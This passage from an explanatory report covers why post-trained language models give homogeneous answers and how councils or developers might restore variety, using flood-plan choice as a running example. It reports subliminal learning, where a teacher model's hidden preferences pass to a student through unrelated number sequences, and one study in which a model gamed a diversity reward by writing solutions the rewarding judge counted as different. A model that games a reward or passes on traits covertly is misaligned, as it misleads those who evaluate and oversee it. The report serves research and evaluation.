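The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three kinds of training in the same order but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues therefore link the timing and sharpness of the loss to the training data. The Instruct line's broader examples restored some variety. It started from a model that had lost 62%, and after its first stage the loss was 38%. But both lines ended with about the same low variety, and the researchers doubt that broader data alone would raise it.

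Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers, and a council wouldn't want planners that differ because they are unreliable. On one set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike, but on instructions with conditions that a program can check, 83% did. The rewards-only models kept most of their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

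Other studies also link narrowing to post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, and traces this to training models to follow instructions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models instead give answers that are too varied for the task.

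### Why typical answers win

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training narrows answers because people like typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored equally for correctness, and checked whether the raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality by the probability a base model assigned to the text. Raters favoured the more typical answers, whether the researchers measured typicality with Meta's Llama 3.1 or the Chinese model GLM 4.5.

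Suppose that the reward for answer y is its true quality q(y) plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Preference training weighs this reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result of that training is

p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, training changes the relative probabilities only through the power γ. If raters favour typical text, α is positive and γ is greater than 1, so training makes already common answers more common, much as lowering the temperature does.

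A preference for typical text makes two models more alike if they already propose the same plan most often, but can make them less alike if they don't. Suppose that a wall, a buyout and a reservoir are equally good, and γ is 3. The first base model proposes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Preference training raises the chance that the two models propose the same plan from 37% to 63%. If the second model's probabilities are instead 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, training lowers that chance from 34% to 27%.

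Raters' preference for typical text can't explain the whole loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and found that it fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after training on example answers, then to 10.8 after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model learned from any ratings. The people and models who write example answers may also lean towards typical text, but the evidence from ratings doesn't show that.

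The three accounts mostly answer different questions. Fortier and colleagues ask where a model's most common answer comes from, Karouzos and colleagues ask which training data remove the alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues ask why raters prefer one good answer to another. The accounts can all be right if pre-training determines which answers are most common and post-training makes those answers more common still.

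Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse example answers would solve the problem, but Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use several teachers with different training. The sandwich metaphor and the partial recovery in the Instruct line suggest that better examples can help, though the low level at which both lines ended suggests that they help only to a limited extent.

### Answers copied from other models

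Models from different companies could pick up the same habits if one learns from another's answers. Companies openly train models on the answers of their own other models, and sometimes covertly on a rival's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models.

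A model trained on another model's answers can keep that teacher's writing patterns through a good deal of later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and twelve models that other groups had developed from those two. Ten of the twelve had received further training without any new answers from DeepSeek-R1. The team replaced each word with its part of speech, counted recurring sequences of three to five parts of speech, and compared the counts with those of several possible teachers. This method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve models, and correctly found no sign of it in the two base models, which had not been trained on its answers.

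These habits are patterns of grammar, though, and a planner could copy a teacher's sentence patterns without copying its preference for walls. It is also hard to tell whether models are alike because one copied another or because they learned from the same text. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) concluded that most of the models it tested showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. But part of its evidence was similarity between answers, which training on the same web text could also produce. *Artificial Hivemind* found that OpenAI's GPT models and some of Alibaba's Qwen models resembled other companies' models unusually closely, perhaps because others had copied them or because their answers were the most typical.

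A direct test would be to train different base models on flood plans from one teacher, train others on plans from separate teachers, and compare the results, but none of these studies did that.

### Two models from one base

Models that share a base can also become more alike when one is trained on another's output, even if that output seems unrelated to the trait it passes on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers, and the student tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note that the preference passed between models with the same base but not from OpenAI's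 GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Later experiments confirmed the effect, but their results differed on how robust it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It largely disappeared when the general instructions that open a conversation differed between training and testing, and it vanished when they adjusted all the student's weights. They concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged.

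Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without the add-on. They trained students on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. With about 26,000 sequences, a student named the cat 87% of the time if they trained a very small add-on and 3% of the time if they adjusted all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, both methods passed on the preference strongly.

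Feng and colleagues also tested whether a shared base is essential. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The results suggest that a shared base isn't necessary but makes the transfer much stronger, though each setting was run only once. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a likely reason: the hidden signal relies on features of a model's internals that other models don't share.

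The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up preferences related to the teacher's, such as a liking for other cities in the same region.

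A vendor might therefore remove every mention of walls from a teacher's answers and still pass a preference for walls to the student, especially if the two models had the same base. Nobody has shown this for a preference as complex as a planning approach. Ordinary prose can also pass a preference to a different family of models, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it does so through faint clues in the wording.

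These experiments don't show that two models with the same base will write the same plan if neither learned from the other. Bommasani and colleagues' results on that question were mixed, and Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company or an architecture had only a modest effect.

### What a buyer can change

Changing the prompt is the easiest option, and it can help if the model can still produce the alternatives. When Fortier and colleagues prompted a base model with three well-known metaphors, it called time a river in 82% of its answers. With less conventional examples, the figure was 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different metaphors. A post-trained planner may respond less to a new prompt, because post-training has already reduced the alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' reasoning and recovered almost no variety.

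If the likeness comes from example answers or ratings, another fine-tune of the same base model can help, but only if its vendor used different examples or ratings. Two vendors who trained Qwen on plans from the same teacher model would be selling nearly the same planner. A council should ask which models wrote the training examples and who or what rated the answers. If a vendor won't say, a method like Jang and colleagues' might identify the teacher from the planner's answers, provided the council's expert can guess which teachers to test.

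If the planners share a base model, the right choice is a planner from another developer, as long as it isn't built on the same base. Changing developers doesn't guarantee a different teacher model, and it does little to reduce the likeness that comes from shared web text, since base models from three developers all used a shadow as a metaphor for doubt.

If web text is the main cause, the council needs a planner that learned from other data, which is the hardest kind to buy. Two collections with no page in common could both consist mostly of writing about walls, so the planner would have to learn from material in which towns moved houses, restored wetlands or let fields flood. Its later training would also have to preserve its tendency to suggest those options.

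## Whether planners can be made to differ on purpose

A council can't retrain its planners, but it can word the request differently, search for alternatives in other ways, choose its planners more carefully, or ask people for options. Developers can also reward variety during training. Some evidence supports each method, though much of it concerns metaphors, product ideas and mathematics. It often shows that answers vary more, but not that they contain more ideas.

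### Wording the request

Rewording a request takes almost no effort. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, with the same 15 models and twelve topics. One asked for a "creative" metaphor. Three others told the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, or to write as a poet known for startling images. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else.

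All five rewordings made the answers more varied. With the poet prompt, effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a set of embeddings varies, rose from 17 to 29 for a single model's answers and from 44 to 120 for all the models' answers together. But the rewordings did little to make the models differ from one another. Four rewordings made the models' average answers 3% to 12% less dissimilar, and the fifth made them 4% more dissimilar, although effective rank between models rose modestly. Rewording seems to make each planner more varied in much the same way, so it helps a council more if the council asks each planner many times than if it asks each planner once.

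A language model also labelled the main idea of 100 answers on each topic for the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual answer. The share of answers with the most common idea fell from 39% to about 19%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which could easily be chance. The count excluded ideas that appeared in fewer than ten of the 100 answers, and the share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might contain many rare new ideas or might just be hard to label. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether quality suffered. For the river town, asking for an unusual plan would probably make walls a less common proposal, but this experiment doesn't show how often planners would propose a buyout instead.

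Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific request, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, whereas asking for several with probabilities most typically produces a range of jokes similar to the range the base model learned. When they asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", they got three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's home. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's email, the last star going out and a disc jockey's collapse.

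The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, as measured by embeddings. People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Asking for one answer | Asking for a list | Asking for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

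A plain list without probabilities achieves nearly all the gain for jokes but little of it for stories, so the probabilities may matter more for longer pieces such as plans. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. In those models, versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests improved quality, according to an AI judge. A council using the method should read a 0.05 beside a buyout as a sign that the answer is unusual, not as a 5% chance that the buyout will work.

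### One list or many conversations

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared many of these methods on one task, inventing products for college students that would sell for under $50. The table gives the average distance between the embeddings of any two ideas in a set of 100, so a higher number means more varied ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
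|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, in equal shares | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random roles | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, revising short drafts to make them more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
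| GPT-4o, plain request for a long list | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making every idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each new conversation | 0.452 |

The last row shows a risk for councils. A model that starts afresh can't see its earlier answers, so it tends to give the same few again, whereas a model writing a list can avoid repeating itself. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* likewise found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. Rather than ask each planner for one finished plan, the council would therefore do better to ask each for a list of short sketches, then have the planners write up the sketches that differ most.

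It could also ask for kinds of plan before asking for plans. In a procedure from *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), a model first generates questions that would divide the possible answers into broad, clearly different groups. Each later request then asks for answers within one group. For the river town, one such question is whether to move the water or the houses. If the model includes that question, some later requests will be for plans that move houses, even if the planner would rarely propose them otherwise. If the model lists only kinds of wall, the later requests will be split evenly among those. But a councillor can read a list of kinds in a minute and notice what is missing, which is much harder with four long plans.

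### Giving planners roles

Random roles, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, made GPT-4o's product ideas about as varied as the pool of ideas from four companies. Random sonnets added much less variety, so the type of variation matters. More eccentric roles, up to Martians, produced ideas less like the students', but those ideas formed new clusters.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the roles of ordinary people produced more varied ideas than those of well-known creative founders, although the difference was smaller with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that a role helps to the extent that it leads the model to ideas the other roles don't. This suggests choosing the roles as a set, as Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) do in *Breaking Homogeneity*. When they added a set of evolved roles to a prompt already designed for creativity,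 the variety of the answers rose by a further 18.6% and their creativity by 6.3%. For the town, an insurer, a river ecologist, the treasurer and the owner of the lowest house would be a more useful set than four famous engineers.

Giving agents different roles doesn't always make their ideas more original. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of GPT-4.1 agents with different roles scored 0.267 for overall creativity, against 0.269 for teams without roles. Their ideas were less novel (0.480 against 0.541) but more useful (0.585 against 0.534). An agent given an ecologist's role may therefore propose a sensible plan with wetlands in it, though not necessarily an original one. That might be enough for a council missing an ordinary option such as a buyout.

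### Asking for something else

A council that receives four plans for a flood wall would naturally ask for a different one. But models often share second choices as well as first ones, so the new plans may also resemble one another. Vague instructions can also reduce variety. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make its product ideas bolder, many of the new ideas involved scents, apparently because the model associated scents with boldness. Similarly, a request for bolder flood plans might produce four walls that all have sensors.

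Naming the alternative works better. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studied problems with several valid solutions and found that models concentrate on one default but can produce the others when cued. A planner that never proposes a buyout may therefore write a good plan for one on request, but someone has to think of a buyout first.

### Searching for a different good plan

Public-sector planners faced a similar problem long before language models. They used mathematical models to find the best solution, but Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, point out that such models leave out some issues that are qualitative, unknown, or not yet revealed by decision-makers. The best solution in the model may therefore not be the best in practice. Brill and colleagues suggest using the model to find a few solutions that perform well on the issues it includes but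 involve very different decisions.

Their method is called Hop, Skip and Jump. It begins with the best solution in the model, then sets targets a little below that best result, and looks for a solution that meets the targets while using as little as possible of what earlier solutions used. If C is the cost of the cheapest plan, xₖ is the amount of measure k in the new plan, and the town accepts 10% extra cost, the search is to

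minimise the sum of xₖ over all measures used so far, subject to total cost ≤ 1.1 × C

Suppose that the town has to protect 100 houses. Protecting one house costs $100,000 with a wall, $110,000 by raising the house, $125,000 with a buyout, and $140,000 by letting farm fields upstream flood. Only 40 of the houses can be raised. For simplicity, these invented costs rise in proportion to the number of houses. The numbers of houses in the three plans that the method finds are:

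| Plan | Wall | Raised | Bought out | Fields | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $10.0 million |
| Least use of the wall | 36 | 40 | 24 | 0 | $11.0 million |
| Least use of every measure so far | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | $11.0 million |

The loss of quality is explicit here, because the council decides how much extra an alternative may cost. If it allows 10% extra, every plan includes some wall. A plan with no wall, in which the town raises 40 houses and buys out 60, costs $11.9 million, so the council would see it only if it allowed at least 19% extra.

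The method can't find a measure that the model doesn't contain. If the engineer's variables were the wall's height, its length and the capacity of the pumps, the search could return very different plans, but they would differ only in those three variables. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes many current decision-support methods for confining attention to a predefined set of alternatives or variables. It proposes exploring combinations of choices instead of a few fixed strategies, but someone still has to list the choices.

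Automated planning, an older branch of AI, has a similar technique. A program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions with their effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In diverse planning, it has to find several sequences that are at least a certain distance apart. A simple distance between plans A and B compares their sets of actions:

distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

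Counting shared actions can mislead. Suppose one plan is to survey the river, borrow money and build a wall. A plan to survey the river, borrow money and buy the houses shares two of four actions with it, so the distance is 0.5. A plan to study old maps, raise taxes and build a wall shares only one of five actions with the first plan, so the distance is 0.8, although both plans build a wall. Other measures compare the states that plans pass through, or the causal links between actions and the conditions they bring about. Both would do better here, because in the two wall plans the houses stay where they are and the wall keeps them dry. But whatever the measure, the program can't use an action missing from its list, so it won't produce a buyout if nobody entered "buy a house".

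A search through text doesn't need such a list. In *Gap Detection*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for directions in an embedding space that are relevant to a request but far from the existing answers. They multiply each direction's relevance by its dissimilarity to the nearest existing answer, and a language model turns the highest-scoring directions into words. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the existing answers are four walls. A fifth wall might have a relevance of 0.9 and a dissimilarity of 0.1, for a score of 0.09. A new football stadium might have 0.1 and 0.9, for the same score. A buyout with 0.7 and 0.4 would score highest, at 0.28, though a real embedding might place it much closer to the walls. Yu and colleagues check whether an answer is valid separately from whether it is new, which is sensible because a direction can lack existing answers simply because it has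 no useful ones.

### Rewarding variety in training

Training methods can go further than prompts because they change which answers a model is likely to give. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes Darling, a method that uses a learned test to sort a model's answers by meaning and rewards variety as well as quality. On five benchmarks, models trained with Darling gave better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes related methods, including one that keeps good but rare answers when selecting training examples and another that directly rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

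Some newer methods let the user control the variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to link different kinds of answer to markers in its input, so that a user could ask for one answer of each kind. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on demand, and reports that this preserves variety during later training on mathematics and programming. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead puts some of the base model's layers back into the finished assistant. This made answers more varied while keeping nearly all of them correct, and it added to the effect of verbalized sampling. A council could ask a vendor to try this with an open model, but not with one whose weights are secret.

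However, training improves whatever the reward measures. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* tested several such rewards on two small Qwen models that solve mathematics problems. An AI judge that was not used in training counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to the same problem.

| Reward during training | Correct on the first try, smaller model | Approaches, smaller model | Approaches, larger model |
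|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 27.8% | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Also different embeddings | 26.5% | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Also different wording | 28.2% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Also different equations | 29.3% | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Also different approaches, as counted by another AI judge | 29.7% | 1.43 | – |

Accuracy mostly held up, but variety fell. In the larger model, training with each of the three rewards for variety left fewer approaches than training on correct answers alone. The reward for different wording made solutions look more varied, but about 81% of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

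Rewarding the model directly for using different approaches also failed. During training, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the judge that gave the rewards and by 38% according to the independent judge. The model had learned to write solutions that the rewarding judge counted as different. A planner trained the same way might learn to present four flood walls as four different approaches to flood management.

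The result comes from small models working on mathematics problems, so it doesn't show that Darling or the newer methods fail. Earlier work on Darling had also explored the formula used in one version of the judge's reward, but with a different judge and training setup. The result does mean that a developer's claim of greater variety needs to be checked by someone whose measure wasn't used in the training.

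Training planners on different data is more promising in principle, because it could change which answer each planner is most likely to give instead of making each one less predictable. The best support comes from Bommasani and colleagues' simple prediction programs, which usually failed the same people less often when they were trained on separate samples. For flood plans, one planner could be trained on engineering manuals, another on the records of towns that moved houses, and a third on writing about wetlands. These specialists might well be worse planners on average, but their independence could make up for that. An easier substitute is to give the same planners different case files, which changes their information but not their training.

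### Choosing planners by their mistakes

Councils that can't train planners can still choose among them. Which company made a planner is a poor guide to how it fails, so the council could test each candidate on a set of past cases and record its mistakes. Suppose planners A and B both fail in the same two of 20 towns, and planner C fails in four others. A council that can recognise a good plan should choose A and C, even though C has the worst record, because at least one of them produces a good plan in every town. Choosing A and B would leave the council without a good plan in two towns.

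For four planners, the council should count the cases in which all four fail, because no choice among the plans can succeed in those cases and figures for pairs can miss them. It should then test the chosen group on new cases, since with few towns and many candidates some group will look good by luck. Past floods are scarce, but the council can use parts of the problem that have known answers, such as peak flows and costs. To test directly for a blind spot, it can also record how often each planner proposes a buyout in towns where engineers chose one.

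The benefit of selecting models in advance can be modest. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared 18 open models, using a score that adds up the quality of each distinct answer in a set of 50. On requests from real chatbot users, the best single model reached 23.8% of the highest possible score, and choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have reached 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. Neither a model's size nor its family was enough to predict when it would do best. The study did not measure shared errors, but the panels Tieman and Markou chose to reduce them also brought only a small gain.

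### Options from people

People can supply ideas that a search through an incomplete list would miss. When students identified the problems and GPT-4o solved them, the products were more varied than when GPT-4o did both, although random roles produced slightly more variety. Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether enough AI ideas would cover everything the students had thought of. As the number of ideas from GPT-4o grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. AI may therefore fail to match some human ideas even when it generates many more ideas.

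On average, potential customers were more willing to buy the AI products than the students', and the AI products were seven times as likely to be among the top 10%. So the reason to include people is that they may think of something the planners leave out, which the planners can then help to develop.

In a 1972 article on foreign policy, the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a more organised way to use people. In his system, called multiple advocacy, officials who really favour different policies argue for them in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate and then decides. A custodian keeps the contest fair by helping advocates who lack staff or information, and by finding an advocate for any important option that has none. George wanted this because officials with more resources can win an argument even when their policy is worse.

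In the river town, the clerk could act as custodian and invite the owners of the lowest houses, a neighbouring town that has moved houses and an ecologist to propose options, giving each of them an engineer's time and an AI planner. Each planner would strengthen an option that somebody already believes in, and a buyout would reach the council as a complete plan instead of a remark from the public gallery. This process takes time, and it fails if the clerk invites only people who want walls.

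### Weak options on the menu

Planners told to differ may fill the approver's options with bad plans. Kissinger's departments did this deliberately, and a planner could do it just by following instructions. The harm depends on how well the approver judges plans. Suppose a council has one plan and adds a second, and the quality of each has a spread of $10 million around its average. The table shows the expected change for the town from adding the second plan.

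| Added plan | If the council picks the better plan | If it picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| As good on average, correlation 0.8 | +$2.5 million | 0 |
| As good on average, independent | +$5.6 million | 0 |
| $10 million worse on average, independent | +$2.0 million | −$5.0 million |
| $20 million worse on average, independent | +$0.5 million | −$10.0 million |

A council that judges well gains nearly as much from a clearly weaker but independent plan as from another good plan that closely resembles the first. If the council can't judge, though, it might approve any weak plan it receives. Weak plans also take time to read, and they can make the favourite look better than it is.

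The evidence partly supports the objection. Padding is a real risk when asking for variety alone, but it isn't inevitable. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, the top single model on the chatbot requests had only 1 billion weights. It ranked first because it gave more distinct answers, 42.6 out of 50 compared with 27.8 for a model picked at random, but their average quality was lower, at 3.0 out of ten compared with 3.7. Verbalized sampling also lost some quality in its basic form, and GPT-4o's output often became nonsense when Terwiesch and colleagues raised the temperature above 1. But the GPT-4.1 teams with roles had more useful ideas, and Darling improved both quality and variety.

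*NoveltyBench* (2025) offers a score that gives little credit for padding. It goes through a list of k answers in order, gives each new answer its quality u from 1 to 10, and gives a repeated answer nothing. Later answers count for less, because a reader may stop before reaching them. With p as the reader's patience,

score = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ, counting only answers that are new

At the benchmark's patience of 0.8, some invented menus for the town would score as follows.

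| Menu, in order | Score |
|---|---|
| Four walls, each with quality 8 | 2.7 |
| A wall (8) and three absurd plans (1 each) | 3.4 |
| A wall (8), a buyout (7) and two more walls | 4.6 |
| A wall (8), a buyout (7), raised houses (6) and flooded fields (6) | 6.9 |

Three absurd plans add less to the benchmark's score than one serious buyout does. But the score depends on an AI model's ratings of quality, and if that model favours walls as the planners do, it may rate a sound buyout as a weak option.

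### Checking that plans really differ

Checking whether plans differ requires a definition of difference. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), *NoveltyBench* treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* looks for a difference in the mathematical tools, how the solution sets up the problem, or the viewpoint. For flood plans, the equivalents would be the means of protection, what the plan treats as fixed, and whose losses it tries to reduce.

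People should then apply the definition to a sample of pairs without knowing which planner wrote which plan. In the mathematics study, two people labelled each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them, so the task is manageable but not easy. An AI judge agreed with the final labels on 85% of the pairs, and it disagreed with both people on only two of the 64 clearest pairs. A judge that passes such a test could sort many more plans, as long as nobody has used it to train or select the planners.

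An automatic measure of difference should also pass a rewriting test. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing their approach, the reworded versions scored as further apart on common measures than solutions with different approaches did. A council's expert could rewrite one wall plan in another style, then use the measure to compare it with the original and with a buyout plan. If the rewrite scores as further from the original than from the buyout plan, the measure is tracking style. Embedding similarity may well fail this test. On the metaphors and other answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, it was higher for a pair with the same idea than for a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They recommend first collecting human judgements of similarity, then testing which measure matches them.

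With only four plans to compare, the council doesn't need any of these scores. It can ask its engineer to name the discovery most likely to rule out each plan, and then check how many of the other plans the same discovery would rule out. If the ground were too soft to carry a wall, none of the town's four plans would work, but a buyout would still be possible.
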